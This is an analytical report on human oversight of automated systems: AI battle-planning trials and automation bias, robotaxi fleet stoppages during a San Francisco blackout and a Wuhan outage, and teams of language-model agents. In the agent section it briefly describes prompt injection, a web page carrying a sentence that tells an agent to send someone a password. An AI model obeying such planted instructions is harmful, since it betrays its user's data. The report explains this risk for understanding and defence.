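Officials again described the error rate as similar to people's. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated afterwards that one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. Claude was more cautious and said some plans would not have worked. In his example, the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder for a person to catch than absurd ones.

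Checking the plans uses up much of the time saved. If a person spends one minute checking each of Claude's ten plans, generating and checking them takes 10 minutes and 8 seconds, or about 61 seconds per plan, which is about five times as fast as planning by hand. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At a minute each, checking the solutions to one problem would take about five hours. The software ranked its options, so a battle manager would probably look only at the first few. It would then be useful to know how often the top-ranked options were valid, but the Air Force has published only overall rates.

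### The best machine against the typical person

The third DASH, in September 2025, required whole plans, such as plans for an airstrike or for defending a disabled ship. Seven teams of programmers worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that software took less than a minute to produce a plan, while people took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best software's plans viable, compared with 48 per cent of the people's plans.

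The 97 per cent figure is for one company's tool, while the 48 per cent is for typical human performance. Comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew, would be fairer, but Henley gives no average for the tools.

The crews also worked in difficult conditions, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems involved space, cyber and naval forces, which most participants had not trained to use. They had one hour and unclassified substitutes for their usual networks, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could read them. People did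 this preparation, and a headquarters may not have time for it when the data changes during a battle.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for use, and that writing such a plan is one of 13 steps in producing an order that units can carry out. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the software had stopped making the kind of weather mistake that Claude described.

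In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. One identified objects, the next matched weapons or other means to them, and the last wrote plans. A captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), but the data were still being analysed. Linking tools makes each one's errors matter more, because the next tool relies on its answer. If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time when its input is right, the chain is right only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

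Another DASH followed in July 2026. Air Force researchers studied how hard the operators had to work, but Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or for the share of viable plans. Ohlund wants later experiments to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic but harder to score, since judges may disagree about which plans are viable.

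### Who follows the machine's advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how often people accept a bad recommendation, which the DASH figures don't show. Its participants were 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. They tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Giving up a right answer because of an algorithm's wrong advice is called *automation bias*, and rejecting an algorithm's good advice is called *algorithm aversion*.

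People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Participants' answers also varied with the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

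The large sample makes the pattern more credible, but the researchers could not assign people's knowledge of AI at random, so those who know more about it may also differ in education, age or interest in the task. Unlike in battle, no lives depended on the answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets were less prone to misjudging the advice than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers had reasons to expect either result, since officers who expect to fight at high speed might defer to a machine, while cadets who study military technology might know when to doubt it.

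The paper acknowledges that its results don't prove the training made the difference. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested. The timing is a bigger problem, because the members of the public had answered by mid-2023, when Horowitz and Kahn published their results, and many people began using chatbots in the following two years. Testing a new public sample at the same time as the cadets would show how much of the gap was due to the date.

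Rejecting a machine's good advice can be as deadly as following its bad advice. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry found, more narrowly, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. On either account, the crew would have done better to rely on the system.

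### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers regard people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. But skills fade without practice, and the machine now does the work that used to provide it.

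Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If designers use a computer because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person can, a person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

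The third DASH counts against part of her argument, because the best software handled hard, unfamiliar problems well while the crews struggled. At least for this step, designers no longer have to leave the hardest planning to people. But the result supports her point about checking. A crew whose own plans are viable about half the time may be unable to spot the few bad plans from a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time. Recognising a good plan may be easier than writing one, but the experiment did not measure this.

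When a machine rarely produces bad plans, even a fairly accurate checker will reject mostly good ones. Suppose a battle manager correctly judges 80 per cent of good plans and 80 per cent of bad ones. If 30 plans in 100 are bad, the manager rejects 24 of them on average, along with 14 good ones, so 63 per cent of the rejections are right. If only three are bad, the manager rejects an average of 2.4 bad plans and 19.4 good ones, so only 11 per cent of the rejections are right. A manager who was usually wrong to overrule the machine would have good reason to stop doing so. This fits earlier research by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, in which people accepted more errors from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied.

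Two-week experiments can't test Bainbridge's warning about practice. The battle managers had learned their job without these tools, and they used that knowledge to tell the programmers what was wrong with the software. The warning applies more to their successors, who may learn the job with the tools from the start. A tool can also teach people something by suggesting unfamiliar options, provided they have time to find out why it suggested them. One sergeant in the July 2025 experiment said he would normally have sent a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, but now also thought of satellites, which would not put a crew at risk.

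### Approving, noticing and taking over

People often say there is a "human in the loop" without specifying what the human has to do. *Approving a recommendation* means accepting, changing or rejecting what the machine proposes, as commanders do when they approve a target from Maven. Both aircraft-identification studies measured this skill with advice on a single question. DASH crews also chose among the machine's options, but the published figures don't show how many bad options they accepted or good ones they rejected.

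Ohlund uses the terms differently, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. He calls a person "on the loop" when the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations and the person makes the final decisions. By the usual definition that person is still in the loop, but the computer has a larger part in deciding which options they consider.

*Noticing that the system has failed* is harder because there may be nothing to prompt people to check. A tool whose weather feed has stopped can go on producing plans that look reliable. The Patriot crews of 2003 had to watch for system failures while deciding whether to engage a target. Neither the surveys nor the published DASH results measured how well people notice such failures. An experimenter could measure this by freezing one data feed during a DASH battle and timing how long the crew took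 to notice.

*Taking over* means doing the machine's work after it has stopped. The DASH runs without tools come closest to testing this, but those crews planned by hand from the start. A crew that loses its software after 30 minutes also has to work out what the software was doing, which orders have gone out and which information is still current. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A crew that needed that long in a one-hour battle would have little time left to act. Experimenters could switch off the tool halfway through and compare the crew's later decisions with those of a crew that had planned by hand throughout. Repeating the test after a year of regular use would show whether skills had faded.

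### Possible remedies

Training is the most common proposal. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and American air defences, and recommend training along with better design and procedures. The West Point results are mildly encouraging, but the nine-country survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it moves people from distrust to overconfidence. Experience with the tools carries a similar risk. One lieutenant was sceptical at the start of the third DASH and trusted the tools more after using them, although some of their plans were only "about 80% solutions". Practice with deliberate faults would teach crews when to distrust a tool. Bainbridge recommended regular manual control and simulator training, but warned that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults.

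Displays can show how uncertain a recommendation is. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) advise designers to use simple numbers and icons when the situation is clear and, when it is complex or uncertain, graphs that stay on the screen. A weapon-matching tool might show the cloud forecast next to each infrared weapon instead of a single score. They drew their advice from 120 articles and revised it using designers' comments, but did not test whether such displays lead to better decisions. A display can't show uncertainty that the software doesn't account for, so the tool that ignored cloud would probably have shown high confidence in its choice.

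A tool could also interrupt less often and at better moments. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, use an imaginary air traffic tool that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If a controller can't understand the advice in time, they may start to ignore it or follow it blindly. Advice that keeps changing makes both more likely. Suppose two plans score 51 and 49 out of 100, and small changes in the data keep reversing their order. The tool could keep showing the first plan until another leads by at least five points. The controller would then have time to read the plan, but it would sometimes be slightly worse than the best available. Larwood and colleagues describe a method for finding such problems but have not tried the remedies on real controllers.

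People can also set limits before the battle, when they have time to think. Commanders could bar the software from proposing an infrared weapon if cloud covers the target, or any attack near a hospital without a separate review. Larwood and colleagues suggest that a system should warn its operator as it approaches the edge of the conditions its designers planned for, though they admit the edge can be hard to detect. Limits can also be wrong, as the Patriot computer's overly broad missile criteria were. Before each operation, commanders would need to recheck their limits against the aircraft and weapons they expect to meet.

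## Robotaxi fleets: when every car asks for help at once

A robotaxi company relies on a small remote staff to help thousands of driverless cars, which works as long as only a few cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and cars run by Waymo, a division of Alphabet, sent more requests for help than the staff could answer promptly. Some cars waited in the street, in front of buses, fire engines and an ambulance. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Their operator, Baidu, had not disclosed the cause five months later.

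### What the car does and what people do

A Waymo car steers, brakes and plans its path with its own sensors and computers. A central service assigns passengers to cars and can call the cars back to their depots. If a car's software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed, it sends a remote assistant a question, such as whether it is safe to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out. The assistant looks at the situation and sends back advice.

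According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not watch any car continuously, and the software can reject their advice. A message typically takes 0.15 seconds to reach staff in the United States and 0.25 seconds to reach staff abroad, so if the connection works, a wait of several minutes means nobody is free to answer. A separate team in the United States handles crashes and works with the emergency services. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped car remotely. If the team can't, somebody has to go to the car and drive it away.

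Remote advice can still strongly influence the car. Seven companies told a US senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Tesla also allowed its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervened.

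In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half the assistants worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether 70 is enough without knowing how often the cars ask for help.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation helped cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The software sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, a precaution Waymo had introduced during its early deployment.

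Most of the times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. One is from Waymo (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
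| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume |
| 17:28 | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call about a car that is blocking a street near a fire. They are still on hold ten minutes later |
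| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives its largest volume of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything.

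Waymo told the Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals during the first hours. The city's records show problems from 14:20, but a car in front of a burning substation may have stopped for a reason unrelated to the signals. Both accounts could be right if the early problems were local and the general backlog began at about 17:00.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo later explained that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 city hearing. The same surge therefore delayed both help for the stuck cars and answers to first responders calling about them.

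### 1,593 stops, not 1,593 cars

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 *stoppage events*, whereas SFCTA says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The Commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 23:00, so some must have stopped more than once. The 829 cars averaged just under two stops each, but the filing does not show how many different cars stopped.

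Not all the stops were at dark signals. Some cars had stopped because of congestion or other drivers, and Waymo says that nobody can be certain, without reviewing each case, that the car needed help. However, the count leaves out waits shorter than two minutes. Even if every recorded stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People retrieved the other cars, at least 63 according to SFCTA, although some were already parked out of the way. The 96 per cent figure does not reflect how long the cars waited, so it would include a car that waited 50 minutes as well as one that waited three. Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, and at the March hearing it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

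### How the queue grows

Some invented figures show how a staff that is ample on an ordinary day can fall behind. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about eight people busy. If 20 people are on duty and the requests arrive at random, fewer than one request in 2,000 will have to wait.

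Now a power cut raises the rate to 12 requests an hour for each car, or 12,000 across the fleet. Answering them all would take 100 people. The 20 people on duty can answer only 2,400 an hour, so the backlog initially grows by 9,600 requests an hour, or 160 a minute.

The backlog cannot grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It stops growing when only 200 cars are moving, since they send 200 × 12 = 2,400 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 800 cars are stopped in the street. On average, each car drives for five minutes and then waits for 20. The fleet gets most of the way to this state in about 15 minutes, even though every assistant works at normal speed.

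Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 600 cars stopped. Sending every car an alert about the power outage would make nine in ten requests unnecessary, leaving few enough for ten people to handle. The company could also withdraw most of the cars if it acted while they could still get through the traffic.

The company can staff for an average hour only if the cars need help for unrelated reasons. In a blackout they all need help for the same reason, and the staff who serve as the fallback are too few to handle the requests. Britain had the same problem in 2023, when its flight-plan computers stopped and the people entering plans by hand could not keep up.

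The order in which remote assistants answer the cars also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers a car in the middle of a line can't get it moving until the car in front moves. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that such gridlock is hard to clear if the company's system treats each car separately. He also speculates that poor management of the queue may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

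### Was the queue the whole explanation?

Several experts at first suspected that the power cut had interrupted the mobile phone network, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that a Waymo spokesperson also mentioned the effect on "local connectivity". In its filing a month later, the company mentioned only the volume of requests. Poor reception may have contributed, but most of the stopped cars eventually drove on, so the connection can't have failed everywhere for the whole evening.

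Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo could certainly have suspended the service earlier. Sam Cooper, who works on incident response there, told the hearing that Waymo had kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That was reasonable for each passenger, but it left more cars in the area as the queue grew. The software's rules also contributed, because a confirmation check that is manageable with a few dozen cars can overwhelm the staff with about 1,000.

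Waymo called the event a novel challenge, and darkened signals on this scale may have been new to its fleet. But the city had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

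Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 20:57 that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. They were still investigating the cause. A traffic officer said in a video published by a news outlet that at least 100 cars were involved.

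In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a passenger says that his car stopped on an elevated ring road and that a journey that should have taken 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". He could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the traffic. The Chinese site FintecDaily reports that another passenger got through within seconds using the SOS button and was also told that the network had failed. The South Korean newspaper ETNews reports that emergency calls did not work properly in some cars and that other vehicles rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

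Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought a break in communication between the cars and the central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The two "network" messages fit his view, but customer service may have been repeating a standard explanation. That so many cars stopped on the same evening is good evidence of a shared cause, but it does not show whether a mobile network, a central server or a software update was at fault.

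What would have helped depends on the cause. In San Francisco, more assistants could have answered more cars. If the cars in Wuhan had lost their connection, extra assistants would have made no difference, and the cars would have needed a way to get off the road by themselves.

### China's response

In April 2026 China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times (*China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). The suspension kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities. Three agencies also called on local governments to review their own programmes and monitor safety more closely. Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after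 Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*).

The freeze stopped fleets from growing, which limits the size of the next failure, but Baidu's competitors kept their existing cars on the road. China was issuing permits again by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In August, Apollo Go cars reappeared in some outer districts of Wuhan. A city transport official had promised in April that the findings would be made public, but in early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed. Without that information, other operators can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

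### When stopping is not a safe state

When one car has a fault, stopping is usually a good choice. It switches on its hazard lights, other drivers go round it, and somebody collects it. The danger grows with the number of stopped cars, even though each car does the same thing. If an ambulance has to pass 20 junctions and stopped cars block one junction in 1,000, it has about a 2 per cent chance of meeting a blocked one. If they block one junction in 50, the chance is about 33 per cent.

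A *minimal risk condition* is the state a car should reach when it can't continue driving. Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. He says a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3, the level at which a person must be ready to take over. Robotaxi companies claim level 4, at which the car has to handle such situations itself. Smith's test is useful because a company can't pass it by showing that a person was available on an ordinary day.

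Several companies told Markey's office that their cars usually pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. This is better than stopping in a lane, but it requires a free space and a way to reach it, and in gridlock there may be neither. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in traffic on 4 July 2026, some until their batteries ran out. Once a car's battery was dead, an answer from a remote assistant could not have moved it.

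Automated ports have a similar problem. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary port whose software pauses docking when it loses contact with its human supervisors, so arriving ships queue outside.

A car still has strong reason to be cautious at a dark junction, because crossing at the wrong moment can kill somebody, whereas waiting usually only causes a delay. To avoid blocking the junction, the car could cross without confirmation when the view is clear, turn into a quieter street and park when it is not, and stop in the lane only if it can do neither. The company would also have to decide in advance how many unanswered requests should make it suspend the service.

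An earthquake would be a harder test, because it could cut power and mobile coverage, block roads and increase the need for ambulances at the same time. Remote staff might lose contact with the cars, and retrieval crews might not get through. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to need extra permits for fleets above a certain size.

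### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo says that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the queue example, reducing requests was far more effective than doubling the staff. However, one wrong message could affect every car in the region, while a mistake by one assistant affects one car. Waymo has also trained its hotline staff further and set up a way to rank problems by urgency. It told the hearing that it now keeps a line of communication open for large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. These are the company's own accounts, and it declined to tell the hearing when it would have more capacity to respond.

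California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*). When officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it (The Robot Report). The rules also set standards for remote staff, require companies to report immobilised vehicles and allow the DMV to limit fleet size (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

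The 30-second rule would have helped the dispatchers in December, but it does not cover the cars' own requests. The two-minute rule works only if the cars can move. During the fire on the evening of the blackout, the city sent messages at 17:32 and 17:37 telling companies to avoid the area. At 17:53 a dispatcher was still on hold about a Waymo car that was blocking the street. A company could now send its order within two minutes and still have a car stuck there. The power to limit a fleet may therefore be the most important of the new rules, because it lets the DMV match the number of cars to the number of people who can help them.

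San Francisco had gone further, asking that companies write emergency plans in proportion to their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. In May 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission's staff asked Waymo how it protected passengers during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had cited the December blackout in objecting that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. According to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), such objections were outside the scope of the review, and road safety was a matter for the DMV.

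By August, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and they kept meeting situations their software was not prepared for (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). On 18 November 2026, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

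Two days later, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). During the blackout, police had directed traffic by hand at some of San Francisco's dark junctions. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop and no longer checks with a remote assistant could drive against an officer's signals.

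## Teams of language-model agents: what coordination gains and how it fails

A *language-model agent* is a language model that can use software tools, such as a web search or a file editor, and keeps working until it has finished a task. Developers can join several agents into a team, in which one agent divides up the work and the others do the parts. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a team had outscored a single agent by 90 per cent on its own research test. Later that year, researchers at Google and MIT gave teams and single agents the same amount of computing and found that the teams did no better on average. Teams scored up to 81 per cent higher than single agents on one kind of task and up to 70 per cent lower on another.

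### Sensors and effectors in software

An agent's sensors are its tool outputs, such as a web page, a file or a screenshot. The model is the decision agent. Its effectors are *tool calls*, commands that send an email, change a file or make a payment. The shared picture is a common memory, or just the messages the agents have sent one another. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a single agent in much the same way, into perception, decision and execution. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) treats agent teams as an extension of sensor fusion.

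Language-model agents combine information much more loosely than radar systems do, because a sentence from another agent usually comes without a numerical estimate of its error. A radar report includes one, so software can weight the report by a formula.

Text can also contain instructions, whereas a false radar echo can make a battery's computer show a missile that isn't there but can't order the battery to fire. A web page can contain a sentence telling the agent to send somebody a password, and the model receives it in the same stream as its user's request. Chen and colleagues call such input mixed-trust.

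Stale reports are a problem here too. After an agent chooses a button from a screenshot, a new window may open before the click lands. The harm from a mistake depends partly on the effector. A misplaced click may do nothing, but a wrong command can delete a folder.

### One question, several workers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team with an orchestrator and several workers. One test task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

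The orchestrator first writes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. The system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words). The orchestrator then creates the workers and gives each one an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. One worker might get the chip makers and another the software companies.

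The workers search at the same time, each with its own context window. Each worker reads its results, decides what to look for next and then sends back a list of names. The orchestrator combines the lists and can create more workers if something is missing. Finally, a separate agent searches the documents for a source for each claim, and the user gets the answer.

This hierarchy is the kind that passes finished tracks upward without the raw data. If a worker lists a director who resigned last year, the orchestrator receives a name that looks like all the others. The agent that adds the sources could even find an old page that supports the outdated listing.

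Anthropic's early versions often failed because the orchestrator gave poor instructions. When it told three workers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while the other two duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Some orchestrators created 50 workers for a simple question. Anthropic then added rules on team size, such as one agent for a simple fact and two to four workers for a comparison.

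The orchestrator also had to wait for every worker in a batch to finish, and could not redirect any of them in the meantime. If each of five workers has a 90 per cent chance of finishing within two minutes, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent.

### More agents or more computing?

Anthropic measured its 90 per cent gain by comparing Claude Opus 4 working alone with a team in which Opus 4 led workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The account omits the scores and the number of questions. It reports that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and teams about 15 times as many as chats, or nearly four times as many as single agents.

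The extra tokens may explain most of the gain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The company writes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. Working in parallel also cut the time taken on complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computing. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, giving a single agent the same tools and about as many tokens as a whole team. The table gives the average share of tasks completed, with some figures calculated from the paper's percentage changes. The separate workers did not communicate, and a program joined their answers without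 comparing them.

| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator and workers | Separate workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

In the same study, peer agents that debated and then agreed on an answer did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35 per cent) and office work (66 per cent).

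Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are fairly independent. One agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third studies how the business runs. Crafting in Minecraft suits a team less well because each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the object. A team of three assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

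The fixed budget of 4,800 tokens made this worse. A single agent took about seven turns on an average task and a team with an orchestrator took about 28, so the single agent had roughly 670 tokens a turn and the team roughly 170. The team also used some of its tokens for messages.

On web research, the task closest to Anthropic's, the orchestrator's advantage almost disappeared once the budgets were equal. This supports the view that much of Anthropic's gain came from extra computing, although the questions and models were different. But a single agent may not be able to use four times as many tokens well, because they can overflow its context window. A fairer comparison would give it the larger budget and let it save notes before replacing a full context window with an empty one.

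Larger teams soon spend most of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their results that gives about 24 turns for three agents and predicts 69 for six and 157 for ten. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team size for building web applications at about eight agents, but it measures efficiency in tokens per agent. That figure can fall simply because each agent does less, and the team's total token use kept rising.

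### How errors grew under each arrangement

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold with separate workers, 7.8-fold with debating peers, 4.4-fold with an orchestrator, and 5.1-fold with a mixed arrangement in which workers reported to an orchestrator and exchanged messages with one another.

The researchers estimated these numbers from the text the agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work that mistakes caused. Across all the tests, single agents failed 53 per cent of tasks, teams with an orchestrator 54 per cent, and separate workers 63 per cent. Separate workers therefore failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents, not 17 times as many. The estimates are also hard to interpret, because the paper defines them by failures of coordination but finds none among the separate workers, who had nothing to coordinate.

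Single agents left out facts they had already established at rates between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent, depending on the case. An orchestrator reduced this to 8.3 per cent and cut contradictions from between 12.3 and 18.7 per cent to 9.1 per cent. The separate workers showed neither benefit. In the mixed arrangement, misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent under an orchestrator alone, so the additional channels created more opportunities for error.

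### Ten steps at 95 per cent

Tian and colleagues describe a chain of agents that books a flight. One agent turns the traveller's request into a search query, another finds flights and a third takes the payment. If the first agent gets the date wrong, the chain can buy the wrong ticket even if the other two make no mistakes.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each correct 95 per cent of the time whatever happened before, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance that all ten are correct is

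0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

To succeed 95 per cent of the time, the chain would need steps that are each about 99.5 per cent reliable.

If a checker after every step catches 80 per cent of mistakes, and the agent retries each of those steps once, the reliability of each step rises to 98.8 per cent. In 100 steps, the agent makes five mistakes on average, the checker catches four, and the retries correct 3.8. The whole chain then succeeds 89 per cent of the time.

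If the same checker looks only at the finished result, and the team restarts once if the checker finds a mistake, the chain succeeds 79 per cent of the time. The team repeats an average of 3.2 steps per task instead of 0.4. A check at the end is also too late if the third agent has already paid for the ticket.

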